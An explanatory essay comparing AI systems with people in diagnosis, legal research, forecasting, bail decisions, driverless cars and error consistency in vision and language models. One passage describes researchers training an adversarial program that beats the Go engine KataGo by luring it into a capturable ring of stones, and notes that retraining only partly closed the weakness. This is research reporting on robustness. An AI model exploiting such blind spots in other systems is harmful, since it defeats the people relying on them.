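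Even here, the model and the physicians only wrote second opinions from records, and nobody used those opinions to treat a patient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey calls the paper excellent but objects to a press release about "emergency room decisions". *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critical letter about the study, accepts that the emergency experiment was well designed. It criticizes another part of the study, in which the model led physicians by 55 points, and argues that this gap does not clearly show that the model was better.

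### Legal research

In a similar contest, the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to four AI products and a group of lawyers (*VLAIR*, 2025). The lawyers all came from one American firm and had experience researching for clients. They had two weeks and could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and fitness to send to a colleague or client for 10%.

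The lawyers scored 69%. Kahn (2025) reports in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI* that ChatGPT scored 74%, Midpage 76%, Alexi 77% and Counsel Stack 78%. The last three are specialist legal products, but they were no more accurate than ChatGPT and scored higher mainly because they cited better sources.

The lawyers scored lower partly because they wrote shorter answers, which more often left out something in the reference answer and so earned only partial marks. They had fewer scores of zero than the machines, and a client who wanted a quick, usable answer might have preferred theirs. The lawyers also scored higher than the machines on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI thinks they had an advantage on questions that called for context, judgement or a comparison of several jurisdictions.

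The overall scores in the Vals AI report are a safer guide than its figures for winning margins. The AI products' average beat the lawyers on 150 questions, and Vals AI puts the typical margin at 31 points when the machines won and 9 points when the lawyers did. Averaged over all the questions, those margins would give the machines a lead of about 21 points, roughly three times their lead in the overall scores, so Vals AI must have calculated the margins differently from the overall scores.

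The choice of products is a bigger problem. Vals AI lets companies withdraw their products before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. The published scores therefore come only from companies that chose not to withdraw, and may overstate how well legal AI performs as a whole. They are still good evidence that some products, including a general chatbot, could beat a typical lawyer at this task in July 2025, when Vals AI collected the answers.

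The advantage did not extend to all legal work. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that in an earlier Vals AI study, from February 2025, lawyers did better at editing contracts and finding information in company filings, while AI tools did better at summarising documents and answering questions about them. Those tools are now nearly two years old, so lawyers may no longer be better at editing contracts.

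### Forecasting

Forecasting has an advantage over exams because nobody can have seen the answers when the questions are set. *ForecastBench* (2024), by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, asks models and people for the probability of future events. The people were 500 members of the public and 39 "superforecasters", so called because of their accuracy in earlier tournaments. Once the outcomes are known, the benchmark gives each forecaster a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

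In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model it had tested. Models had already overtaken the public. The institute calculated that if models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4.5 several times, so the gap may already have closed.

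The human score here is the median forecast of a panel of superforecasters, which few organisations have. A company that relies on one analyst's forecasts might have gained from switching to a model well before models could match the panel. As with SuperGLUE, the comparison also depends on an adjustment. People answered their questions in the summer of 2024 and newer models answered later ones, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was.

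### Bail

Bail is the most instructive case, because the decisions were real and the researchers had to work out what would have happened if judges had decided otherwise. After an arrest, a judge chooses whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; journal version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the records of New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. It used each defendant's age, current charges and criminal history. The judges knew all this and could also see the defendant and hear the lawyers.

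Some of the judges' mistakes are easy to see. Of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, judges released nearly half, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. Showing that the algorithm would have done better overall is much harder because of the selective labels problem. As *The Selective Labels Problem* explains, a defendant can miss a court date only if a judge has released them, so there is no outcome to show whether the judge was right to jail the others.

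An algorithm may look accurate on court records only because a judge has already jailed the defendants whose risk it would underestimate. For example, a judge sees 100 defendants who look identical on paper and jails 40 who seem agitated or evasive. Of the 60 released, 6 miss their court date, a rate of 10%. An algorithm that learns from these records will put the risk at 10% for all 100 and may recommend releasing everyone. But if the judge read the defendants correctly and 40% of those jailed would have fled, releasing everyone would lead to 22 missed dates (6 + 16), more than double the 10 forecast. Bank loans present the same difficulty, since a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

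Kleinberg and colleagues got round the problem by using the differences between judges, in four steps.

1. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see much the same mix of defendants.
2. The researchers took the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges. These judges released about 83% of the people before them, so the outcomes are known for a large majority.
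3. Among those released, the algorithm "jailed" the riskiest on paper, one after another, until as many people were in jail as under a stricter group of judges.
4. The researchers then compared the share of missed court dates with the share under the stricter judges.

The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth, and their rate of missed court dates was 9.9% lower. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of extra people to jail, the rate would have fallen by 20.1%. It could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more of the defendants. These estimates don't require guessing how anyone would have behaved, because everyone the algorithm leaves free was in fact released.

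This method can test what happens if the algorithm jails someone whom a judge released, but not what happens if it releases someone whom a judge jailed. The paper's best-known estimates cover both. The researchers calculate that if the algorithm had ranked all defendants, missed court dates could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could have fallen by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. (The paper's summary calls this outcome "crime", but it is mainly failure to appear.) To get these figures, they had to assume how jailed defendants would have behaved, starting from released defendants with similar records. Selective labels make this step doubtful. The gains shrank but did not disappear when they made the assumption more pessimistic. The comparison of lenient and strict judges is stronger evidence, and it also favors the algorithm.

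Judges may care about more than missed court dates, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally, and an algorithm that predicts one outcome could do worse on the others. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm's choices could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull show that the outcomes missing from selectively labeled data can bias an algorithm's predictions and make discrimination in them harder to detect, and they developed a way to correct for this in bail cases.

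Judges seem to have done worse because what they picked up in the courtroom that was not in the file misled them more than it helped, which would not have surprised Meehl. In the example, the agitated defendants were mostly no more likely to flee than the calm ones. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict what the judges would decide, instead of what defendants would do. Its predictions capture a judge's usual policy without the case-to-case variation, and following them gave better results than following the judges themselves. The researchers found similar results in a national dataset.

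### The kind of decision machines win

Each of these comparisons had a question fixed in advance and an answer that could be checked. The patient had one published diagnosis, the legal question had a reference answer, and the defendant either turned up in court or did not. Much of the difficulty of professional work comes earlier, in deciding what the question is. An algorithm could outperform judges on bail decisions once the law had reduced them to a single prediction. Machines have a weaker record on tasks where nobody can write down the answer beforehand, such as designing evaluations, which METR tested.

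The tasks on which machines have beaten people are also a biased sample. Researchers run comparisons where performance is practical to score, and those are the tasks on which a system is easiest to train and tune. People are not necessarily better at everything else. They may be just as inconsistent when they choose a strategy or appoint a manager, but no one has a way to score those decisions that would show it.

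Test conditions matter as much as the task. The physicians in Microsoft's study questioned a language model, and the New York algorithm never jailed or released anybody. When a machine's decisions affect the public, people's reactions also affect the result. Kahn describes an experiment with beauty product advertisements by business professors at New York University and Emory University. Advertisements made entirely by AI raised click-through rates by 19% in an online trial, but when people learned that AI had made an advertisement, they became almost a third less likely to buy the product. Patients and defendants might also react to learning that a machine was involved, and a simulation with a written case file will not detect that. Microsoft plans to have real patients talk to MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston while physicians assess them independently, but EconoTimes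 reports that the company has given no start date.

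## Is being better on average enough?

The argument for giving a decision to whoever is wrong less often treats all mistakes as equally bad. If some mistakes do much more harm than others, a machine can make fewer mistakes than people and still do more harm overall.

Kahn argues that nobody would want an AI system for reading medical scans that was better than doctors at finding anomalies on average but more likely to miss the most aggressive cancers. To see how a system could be both, suppose a clinician and a machine each read the scans of 100 patients, all of whom have a tumour. Twenty of the tumours are aggressive and 80 grow slowly.

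| | Clinician | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive tumours missed, out of 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Slow tumours missed, out of 80 | 8 | 1 |
| All tumours missed | 10 | 6 |
| Loss, if a missed aggressive tumour counts ten times | 28 | 51 |

Suppose a clinician misses two aggressive tumours and eight slow-growing ones, while a machine misses five aggressive tumours and one slow-growing one. The machine misses fewer tumours overall. But if missing an aggressive tumour does ten times as much harm as missing a slow-growing one, the machine does more harm, with a total of 5 × 10 + 1 = 51 compared with the clinician's 2 × 10 + 8 = 28.

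The figure of ten is a guess, so it helps to know how low it could be before the conclusion changes. If missing an aggressive tumour does *r* times as much harm, the clinician's loss is 2*r* + 8 and the machine's is 5*r* + 1. The two are equal when *r* is 7/3, or about 2.3, and above that the clinician does less harm. A hospital therefore only needs to decide whether missing an aggressive tumour is more than 2.3 times as bad, which it surely is for a cancer that could soon kill the patient.

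An overall score also depends on the mix of cases. At a specialist centre where half the tumours were aggressive, with the same miss rates, the machine would miss about 13 in 100 and the clinician still 10, so the machine would do worse even on a plain count of misses.

Weighting mistakes by their consequences corrects the comparison with people, but the machine is still judged against them. The machine's loss of 51 is bad only because the clinician's is 28. If nobody read the scans, all 100 tumours would be missed and the loss would be 280, so the machine would be a great improvement where there is no clinician. Weighting also requires a breakdown of each side's errors, which BP did not have for its safety exam.

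### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

An average can also hide a weakness that almost never matters in ordinary use. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays well above the level of human professionals, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained another program to beat it. The attacker's best-known method was to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surround and capture it. KataGo failed to save the ring even when it ran ten million steps of search before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

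KataGo's developers then trained it on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how much that helped. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. The developers added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even though that version ran more than 65,000 steps of search per move. The original attack had won more often against an undefended KataGo, so the extra training made the program harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness. People can easily play the same positions correctly.

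These results are more than two years old and may not hold for current programs, but they show that a program can be superhuman and still have a serious flaw. KataGo's rating is an average over games against opponents who are trying to play good Go and hardly ever create the rings. Suppose the fatal position comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000. Losing all of those games would barely change the program's rating, but an opponent who can produce the position at will can win most games.

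An average predicts results only on cases like those used to calculate it. This matters most where someone gains by finding the exceptions, as fraudsters do with a system that screens payments. The Go program KataGo, for example, can be tricked into losing a ring of stones. Human experts have blind spots too, but a professional who lost this way would probably see through the trick after a few games, while every copy of KataGo will keep losing to it until the developers retrain the program.

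Few people try to make cars crash. Most difficult cases arise in ordinary traffic, so average results are better evidence in driving than in Go.

### The careful and competent driver

Lawmakers who write rules for driverless cars have to say which human drivers the cars should match. Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that British roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles.

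Reducing injuries and matching a careful, competent driver are separate aims, and a self-driving car can meet either one without the other. Suppose the average driver has 4 injury crashes per million miles and a careful, competent driver has 2. A car with 3 would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would be less safe than a careful driver. A car with 1.5 would be safer than a careful driver, but it could still increase injuries if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

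The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. The Department for Transport published a draft for comment in June, in *Automated Vehicles* (2026). ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft in September in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

The draft sets the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport considers this higher than the average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. This standard is stricter than the replacement argument requires, because a driverless taxi replaces whoever would otherwise have been driving, and late on a Saturday night that person may not be careful.

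Nobody has a precise definition of a careful and competent driver, so the draft describes how one behaves. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, and driving predictably. One principle is that manufacturers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A car that made its passengers safer but put cyclists at greater risk could therefore fail even if it reduced injuries overall. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

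The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target for self-driving cars, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to yield statistically meaningful crash rates in the near future, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Officials must also decide whether to authorise a car before it has driven enough miles to produce useful crash figures. These are good reasons not to make a target a condition of authorisation, but weaker reasons not to set one later, once cars have driven many millions of miles.

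International rules take the same approach. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. A driverless system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, show that their tests and simulations are credible, and monitor their cars after they go on sale. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries can opt out before the regulation takes effect, which the Department for Transport expects in early 2027.

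The UN regulation calls the competent and careful driver a "general concept". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers define a reference driver, list the behaviours they expect, or do both, as long as they explain their choice. Two companies could then meet the same legal standard by comparing their cars with different reference drivers.

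### How to compare crash rates

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, publishes a detailed comparison of its cars with human drivers. Comparing raw crash counts would be misleading, because Waymo must report any contact that causes any damage, while police records omit most minor scrapes between human drivers. Waymo's comparison accounts for this and other differences.

- **Severity.** It compares crashes with similar outcomes, such as an injury, a serious injury or an airbag going off, and gives less attention to minor damage.
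- **Under-reporting.** American regulators estimate that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.
- **Roads.** The human figures cover passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the same counties, without freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor match for either.
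- **Vehicles instead of crashes.** If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo counts its own cars one by one, so it has to count human-driven cars the same way. Otherwise human drivers would seem to crash about half as often as they do.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company announced the figure in September.

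| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo calculates that people driving the same distance as its cars would have had 841 more crashes that caused an injury. The cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. The count includes every crash, whoever was at fault.

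The adjustment for under-reporting makes little difference. Without it, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be about three quarters lower than the human rate. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about 3 crashes, where people would have had about 58. That count could easily have been higher by chance, but even 9 crashes would be 84% fewer than 58.

In the tumour example, the ranking depended on the weights because the machine did better on slow tumours and worse on aggressive ones. Waymo's cars did better than human drivers at each level of severity in the table, so they rank ahead however these outcomes are weighted.

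Deaths are the main gap in the evidence. Waymo groups them with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Suppose people had one fatal crash per 100 million miles on these roads. Cars that were exactly as dangerous would have a 7% chance of driving 271 million miles without one, so even a record with no fatal crashes would not quite meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

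The results also don't establish that Waymo's cars meet the British standard, because the comparison is with all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, or can calculate a crash rate for such driving without that figure. To match Waymo on injury crashes, though, careful and competent drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver, which is possible but would be a remarkable difference.

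Newer cars explain little of Waymo's safety advantage. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, injury claims against Waymo were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models. Time of day might explain some of it, because crashes are more common late at night and Waymo lacks the data to adjust for that. Analysts also point out that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The figures are strong evidence of how safely Waymo's cars drive on those roads, but only weak evidence of how they would handle a country lane in snow. They don't cover other companies' cars.

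### Crashes that people would rarely cause

Kahn accepts that driverless cars would probably cause far fewer accidents than people, but he calls their mistakes alien. He writes that a car may suddenly veer into oncoming traffic, or drive into the side of a white truck because its sensors cannot distinguish the truck from a cloudy sky. He does not identify the accidents he has in mind, so it is hard to tell how common they are or whether current cars still cause them.

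Waymo's figures suggest that its advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 2 injury crashes that involved no other vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, compared with about 72 expected from human drivers. At intersections they had 15, compared with 404 expected. Nine head-on collisions set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, but the difference is not statistically significant. The figures do not show which vehicle was on the wrong side of the road.

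Rear-end collisions stand out most. Waymo's cars had 88 that caused an injury, about half as many as human drivers would have had. But these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. Here too, the figures do not show which vehicle was in front. One possible explanation is that Waymo's cars sometimes brake when the driver behind does not expect it.

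Crashes may depend on the human driver as well as the machine. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should test AI together with people much more often. They accept that driverless cars need thorough testing on their own, but note that these cars share the road with human drivers. Driving like a person can then be part of driving safely, because others must be able to predict what a car will do. The British draft calls for predictable driving for this reason.

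Some dangerous behaviour does not appear in crash rates. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), American regulators opened an inquiry on 9 November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that may drive past stopped school buses. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but they rarely drive on after stopping if they can see a child in the road.

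Waymo recalled its cars to correct the fault and said all of them had the new software by November 2025. Most of the violations happened after that, and the regulators want to know whether the correction failed. A company can change the behaviour of thousands of cars at once, which is impossible with human drivers, but it can also leave the same fault in all of them.

An evaluator who looked only at injuries would miss this problem until a car hit a child. The British Act requires a car to be safe and, separately, to pose an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The second requirement could reveal the problem earlier.

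### How safe the public wants the cars to be

British research suggests that many people want driverless cars to be safer than an average driver, but it doesn't clearly show how much safer. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never has an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. All respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to choose. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

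People who answer consultations are not representative of the public, and many of them work in the industry. The Department for Transport therefore also commissioned six workshops with members of the public. Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and liked it more once they understood that it was higher than average. But they found the phrase vague, and thought about good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. One suggested using the advanced driving exam as the standard, and others liked the idea.

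A survey by DG Cities found that requiring self-driving cars to drive better than careful and competent humans could significantly increase public support, although many respondents did not treat safety as a priority. People also responded better to descriptions of the cars' safety features than to reminders of human error, so companies that advertise their cars by comparing them with bad drivers may be using the less persuasive message.

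None of this produced a figure such as twice or ten times as safe. Survey answers also might not predict how people would react to a real death. Kahn thinks the public's unease reflects a wish for control and predictability. He argues that people forgive human drivers because they believe the right policies can improve them, but are uncomfortable with a machine that kills for reasons nobody can explain, even if it kills fewer people.

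### Does a stricter standard cost lives?

The main objection to a strict standard is that human drivers keep crashing while everyone waits for a car that meets it. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, but a simple calculation shows why it is plausible.

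Suppose that 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and that driverless cars could do half the driving. Cars that were 20% safer than human drivers would save 100 lives a year, and cars that were 80% safer would save 400. If the safer cars are five years away and the government waits for them, 500 more people will die during those years than if it had allowed the first cars immediately.

The calculation assumes that the better cars arrive on time either way. If the first cars caused a scandal and the government banned all driverless cars just as the better ones became ready, a 15-month ban would cancel out the 500 lives saved. But companies learn from experience on the road, so an early start could also bring the better cars sooner. Supporters and opponents of a strict standard could agree on the value of a life and still disagree about which of these effects is larger.

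Delay can also do harm when driverless cars are already in use. When its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, taking the fleet off the road for a year would have led to about 45 more such crashes. Britain's Department for Transport also expects that requiring driverless cars to be safer than careful and competent human drivers would delay their introduction and their safety benefits.

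The average hides large differences between drivers, which is a better argument for a stricter standard than discomfort with machines. In the earlier example, the average driver had 4 injury crashes per million miles and the careful driver had 2. Careful drivers who switched to a car that had 3 would raise their risk of an injury crash by 50%. Injuries would fall overall, but some of the safest people on the road would be worse off, and they might not know it. Requiring the car to match careful drivers prevents this.

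A stricter standard also guards against errors in measurement. A car that seems 10% safer than human drivers in a small trial may be more dangerous than they are, and a regulator that requires a larger lead is less likely to approve it by mistake. This reason gets weaker as evidence accumulates, so it justified more caution about Waymo after one million miles than it does after 271 million.

Unpredictability is a weaker reason to reject a system that is safer on average than Kahn's account suggests. A pedestrian killed by a drunk driver had no more control over the event than one killed by a software fault. If strange accidents are no worse for their victims than familiar ones, it is hard to justify accepting more deaths to avoid the strange ones. Predictability matters when it helps other people avoid a crash, but that benefit is already counted as part of safety.

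The careful and competent standard therefore seems justified, while a much higher one would need evidence that it prevents more deaths than it causes by delaying driverless cars. The choice of standard matters more for companies whose cars are only slightly better than human drivers than for Waymo, whose cars could stay on the roads where they now operate even if the rule allowed them only a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver.

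Regulators can also ask more of machines without raising the standard for average performance. They can require a company to correct a particular fault, such as driving past stopped school buses, and restrict its cars near schools until it does. The cars could keep driving elsewhere, where their record is better than people's.

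## Do machines make the same mistakes as people?

When a self-driving car drives off past a stopped school bus while a child is crossing, it is alarming partly because human drivers so rarely do it. To find out how far a machine's mistakes differ from people's, researchers have to compare the two case by case, because similar error totals can be made up of different mistakes. For example, BP's model and an engineer could each miss 8% of the safety exam without missing any of the same questions.

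### How error consistency works

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It captures how far two decision-makers fail on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The two agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Geirhos and his co-authors put the agreement into Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters:

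κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the share of cases on which two decision-makers would both be right or both be wrong if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are *p* and *q*, they would both be right on a share *pq* of the cases and both wrong on (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so expected agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Suppose two decision-makers are each 90% accurate on 1,000 cases, so each makes 100 errors. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of cases. If they share 55 errors, each makes another 45 alone. They then disagree on 90 cases and agree on 910, so κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

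| Shared errors | Cases on which they agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 55 | 910 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 820 | 0 |
| 0 | 800 | −0.11 |

A machine and a doctor can agree on 80% of cases without sharing any errors, because both are usually right. A company that advertises 80% agreement with doctors could therefore be selling a system whose mistakes are all different from theirs.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give κ a more intuitive meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two decision-makers are equally accurate, κ is the share of cases on which one would have to copy the other, while deciding the rest independently, to produce the same overlap. In the example, copying 500 cases would carry over 50 errors, and the other 500 would add 5 shared errors by chance, for a total of 55.

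### What counts as a high score

The fair ceiling for a machine's κ with people is the average κ between pairs of people who judged the same cases, rather than 1, because people do not reach 1 with each other. If one person mistakes a blurred dog for a cat and another gets it right, no machine can match both. If the average between people is 0.4, a machine that scores 0.4 with people makes mistakes that match a person's as well as another person's typically do.

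A difference in accuracy also lowers the highest possible κ. If one decision-maker is 90% accurate and the other 70%, they can agree on at most 80% of cases, which happens when the better one is wrong only where the worse one is wrong too. Expected agreement is 66%, so κ cannot exceed about 0.41. A machine that makes no errors has a κ of 0 with anyone who makes some. If neither makes any, κ is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

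Estimates of κ are unreliable when there are few errors. If each side makes ten errors, one more shared error raises κ by 0.11 in a test of 100 cases (90% accuracy) and by about 0.10 in a test of 1,000 cases (99% accuracy). The measure therefore works worst for very accurate systems, unless researchers make the test harder. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 cases, hard enough that accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%.

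### People and image networks

Geirhos and his co-authors compared people with neural networks that recognise objects. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. In the largest experiment, each of 1,280 images combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and the shape determined the right answer.

The average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. The networks in the study were generally more consistent with one another than people were. The highest value, 0.793, was between two networks of different designs, with 18 and 121 layers.

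Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies. The low scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because differences in accuracy limit how high κ can be. People named the shape about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%, because it relied mostly on texture. With accuracies that far apart, κ cannot exceed about 0.12, and ResNet-50 scored more than half of that. A network trained to rely on shape scored 0.195 with people, but it also named the shape more often, which raised its limit. The experiment does establish that the networks processed the images differently from people, but the gap in accuracy already showed much of this.

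The general finding is better supported than the rankings based on it. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later dataset with 52 networks and calculated the uncertainty in every score. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than any network was with them, but no network's score was clearly different from those ranked next to it. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been second in error consistency.

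### Do more accurate machines err more like people?

By 2025 the best networks had caught up with people on distorted images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) wanted distortions that could not have appeared in the networks' training data, so for *LAION-C* they invented six, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated photographs or scattering stickers over it. Nineteen people judged 11,400 images in a laboratory. Averaged over the six distortions, the best person was right 55.2% of the time and the best of 58 models was right 67.5% of the time.

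Error consistency (κ) between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach superhuman accuracy by means unlike people's, and that better performance now goes with less human-like vision. The sticker results support this interpretation, because some models still identified the object when stickers at the highest intensity covered about 92% of it, probably from what was left of the background. The κ values are weaker evidence because each image had only one human response. There is therefore no way to calculate how consistent people are with each other on these images, and 0.45 could be close to that level or well below it.

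Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects such as bears and bicycles, which ten people had already judged. The people were right 72% of the time on average, and their mean κ with one another was 0.489, which served as the ceiling for the models' κ with people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the ceiling. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of it.

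The highest scores were 0.54 to 0.59, with Claude Opus 4.6 first. These are above the average for two people but within the human range, since the person most typical of the group scored 0.616 against the other nine. The ceiling also does not reflect how much individuals differ. Some pairs of people had a κ of only 0.150 and others 0.812, so many of the models below the ceiling agreed with the group more than some people agree with each other.

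Part of the shortfall may come from how κ is calculated. Athreya and Malladi argue that κ can vary freely whatever a model's accuracy, but Klein and colleagues prove that accuracy limits its range. A model that named every silhouette correctly would score 0, even if its vision worked exactly like a person's. The count of four could also easily change with a new set of images, because the test used only 80 instead of the recommended 1,000.

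Those four models still matter for Kahn's dilemma. A system that made every human error could not outscore people, but matching the ceiling requires far fewer shared errors, because people share only some of their errors with each other. A machine can therefore be both superhuman and as human-like as a typical person on that task if it fails where people usually fail but avoids some of their individual slips.

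A model's resemblance to people on one task is poor evidence that it will resemble them on another. Athreya and Malladi also tested which of three colours or objects models picked as the odd one out. The models that chose most like people on one test were often only average at matching people on the next.

### Giving the same wrong answer

Error consistency does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If one doctor mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and another mistakes it for a panic attack, κ counts them as agreeing. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds misclassification agreement, which measures how often both sides give the same wrong answer in cases where both are wrong, again corrected for chance.

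In the earlier example, two decision-makers were both wrong on 55 cases. If there were 16 possible answers, each given equally often, they would give the same answer about 6% of the time by chance. If they gave the same wrong answer on 40 of the 55 cases, or 73%, their misclassification agreement would be (0.73 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06), or about 0.71.

Xu and colleagues used both measures to test 31 models on images that became harder to recognise. The difficulty of blur is hard to compare directly with that of lost contrast, so they sorted the distortions by how much human accuracy fell. They left out the most distorted images because people were only guessing on them, so their errors had no meaningful pattern for models to match.

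On moderately difficult images, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer, as if the distortion suggested a particular other object. Several models came close to matching people's wrong answers, but were less close in which pictures they got wrong. On harder images, people's errors varied more from person to person. When contrast was very low, people largely agreed on which pictures were too hard but not on what they thought they saw.

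The ranking of models by how closely their errors resembled people's also changed with difficulty, which a single score for human-likeness would not show. Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small patches, erred more like people than vision transformers did on moderately hard images. On very hard images the order reversed, and under heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Models trained on both pictures and text did well throughout.

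None of the 31 models Xu and colleagues tested approached the human ceiling overall, but most of them were older image networks. The four models that succeeded in Athreya and Malladi's study were recent commercial ones, which may explain the different results. The two studies also used different images, though, so it's too early to say that newer models have closed the gap in general.

### Machines share each other's mistakes

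Two machines can be compared in the same way, and the evidence covers language as well as vision. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

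Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. So as models improve, their remaining mistakes may become more alike.

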